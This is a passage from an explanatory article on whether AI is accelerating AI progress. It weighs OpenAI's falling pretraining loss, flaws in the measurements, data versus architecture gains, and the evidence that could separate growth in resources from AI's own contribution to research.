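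The acceleration may be partly a recovery from a bad period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training. A pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to make its pretraining runs larger, and that once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research and use computing power it had already built up.

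The change looks much smaller over a longer period. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with a loss of 0.91. If the model at 0.76 was the one that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, loss fell by 0.15 in three and a half years, or about 0.043 a year, which is only twice the slow rate. Like the jump in weight from Sputnik to Sputnik 2, the recent fall may partly reflect capacity that had gone unused. But gw does not claim to have proved this explanation, and AI may have helped OpenAI's researchers fix whatever had left that capacity unused.

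The measurements have weaknesses too. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are usually harder to predict, so the change may have hidden some progress in 2024. The sample of code was small. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. A model can also improve at predicting code simply because its makers put more code into its training data.

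Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the same point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he published the company's loss curve.

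Since early 2026, loss has fallen seven times as fast as before, but the Epoch Capabilities Index has not broken sharply from its old trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

### Where the improvements came from

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) separated the effects of better data and better model designs on pretraining. They trained small models on combinations of the public data and public methods of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing needed for a given result 12-fold, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. They warn that data quality may matter less for large models, and that many design improvements were valuable mainly because they made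 very large training runs possible.

This finding gives some support to both sides. Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that automated researchers could test many ways of choosing data, so AI might speed up this kind of progress a lot. But the supply of human writing is limited, and so are the gains from choosing it better. If AI-written training data doesn't make up the difference, the largest source of past gains could run out.

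Acceleration can also come from a new method that spreads from one company to another. Nostalgebraist, the blogger who had questioned Cotra's inputs, observed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 speed-up in Epoch's index was a speed-up at OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their rate of progress also roughly doubled. Some people attributed Anthropic's speed-up to AI coding agents, but nobody had explained OpenAI's that way, because agents in 2024 were not good enough. Each company may instead have sped up because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, OpenAI earlier than Anthropic. If so, each got one doubling from the new method, and neither case shows that AI's help will keep producing more doublings.

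Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures. One of them, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no speed-up, which also fits this explanation. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies had not focused on those conditions in reinforcement learning. An improvement in general research ability would probably have helped on WeirdML too.

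### Data that could separate feedback from resources

Raschka wrote that he would like to see OpenAI's loss figures plotted against the computing used in training. If each model's loss is what the old methods would have reached with the same computing, spending on more computing explains the fall in loss. If loss at a fixed amount of computing is falling faster than before, the methods are improving faster, but people rather than AI could still be responsible. To tell whether AI contributed, researchers would also need to know how many people worked on the methods and how much computing they used for experiments.

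| What to measure | If resources explain the speed-up | If AI feedback explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at a fixed amount of training computing | Falls at about the old rate | Falls faster and faster |
| Better methods found per researcher and per experiment | Steady or declining | Rising as AI improves |
| Companies with equal budgets but different use of AI | Similar progress | Heavier users pull ahead |
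| Progress after spending stops growing | Slows | Slows less, or keeps accelerating |

Companies could measure AI's help by assigning research tasks at random to teams with and without the newest systems. Researchers' own estimates of the speedup aren't enough. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, when it had made them 19 per cent slower. AI tools are far better now, but people may still misjudge how much time they save. However, short trials would miss any effect that takes months to appear, such as choosing a better line of research.

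Sarma and colleagues think the most relevant early sign of rapid gains is AI's effect on the speed of AI research, and they want companies to track it in a standard, shareable form. They suggest that governments reconsider their plans if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent is about half that threshold, if the two measures are comparable. Companies have good commercial reasons to keep the figures needed for this tracking secret, as OpenAI acknowledged when it published its losses.

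The price of computing is a less direct clue for outsiders. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd reasoned that if algorithms improved quickly while the supply of chips lagged, each chip would become more useful and the price of computing should rise. He saw signs that it might be rising, but booming demand for AI products would also raise it. He thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

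The clearest evidence may come when companies can no longer increase their spending so quickly. Computing power, investment and AI's share of the research are all rising together, so any of them could explain faster progress. If spending levels off and methods keep improving at an increasing rate, it will be much harder to explain the acceleration unless AI is speeding up the research that improves it.
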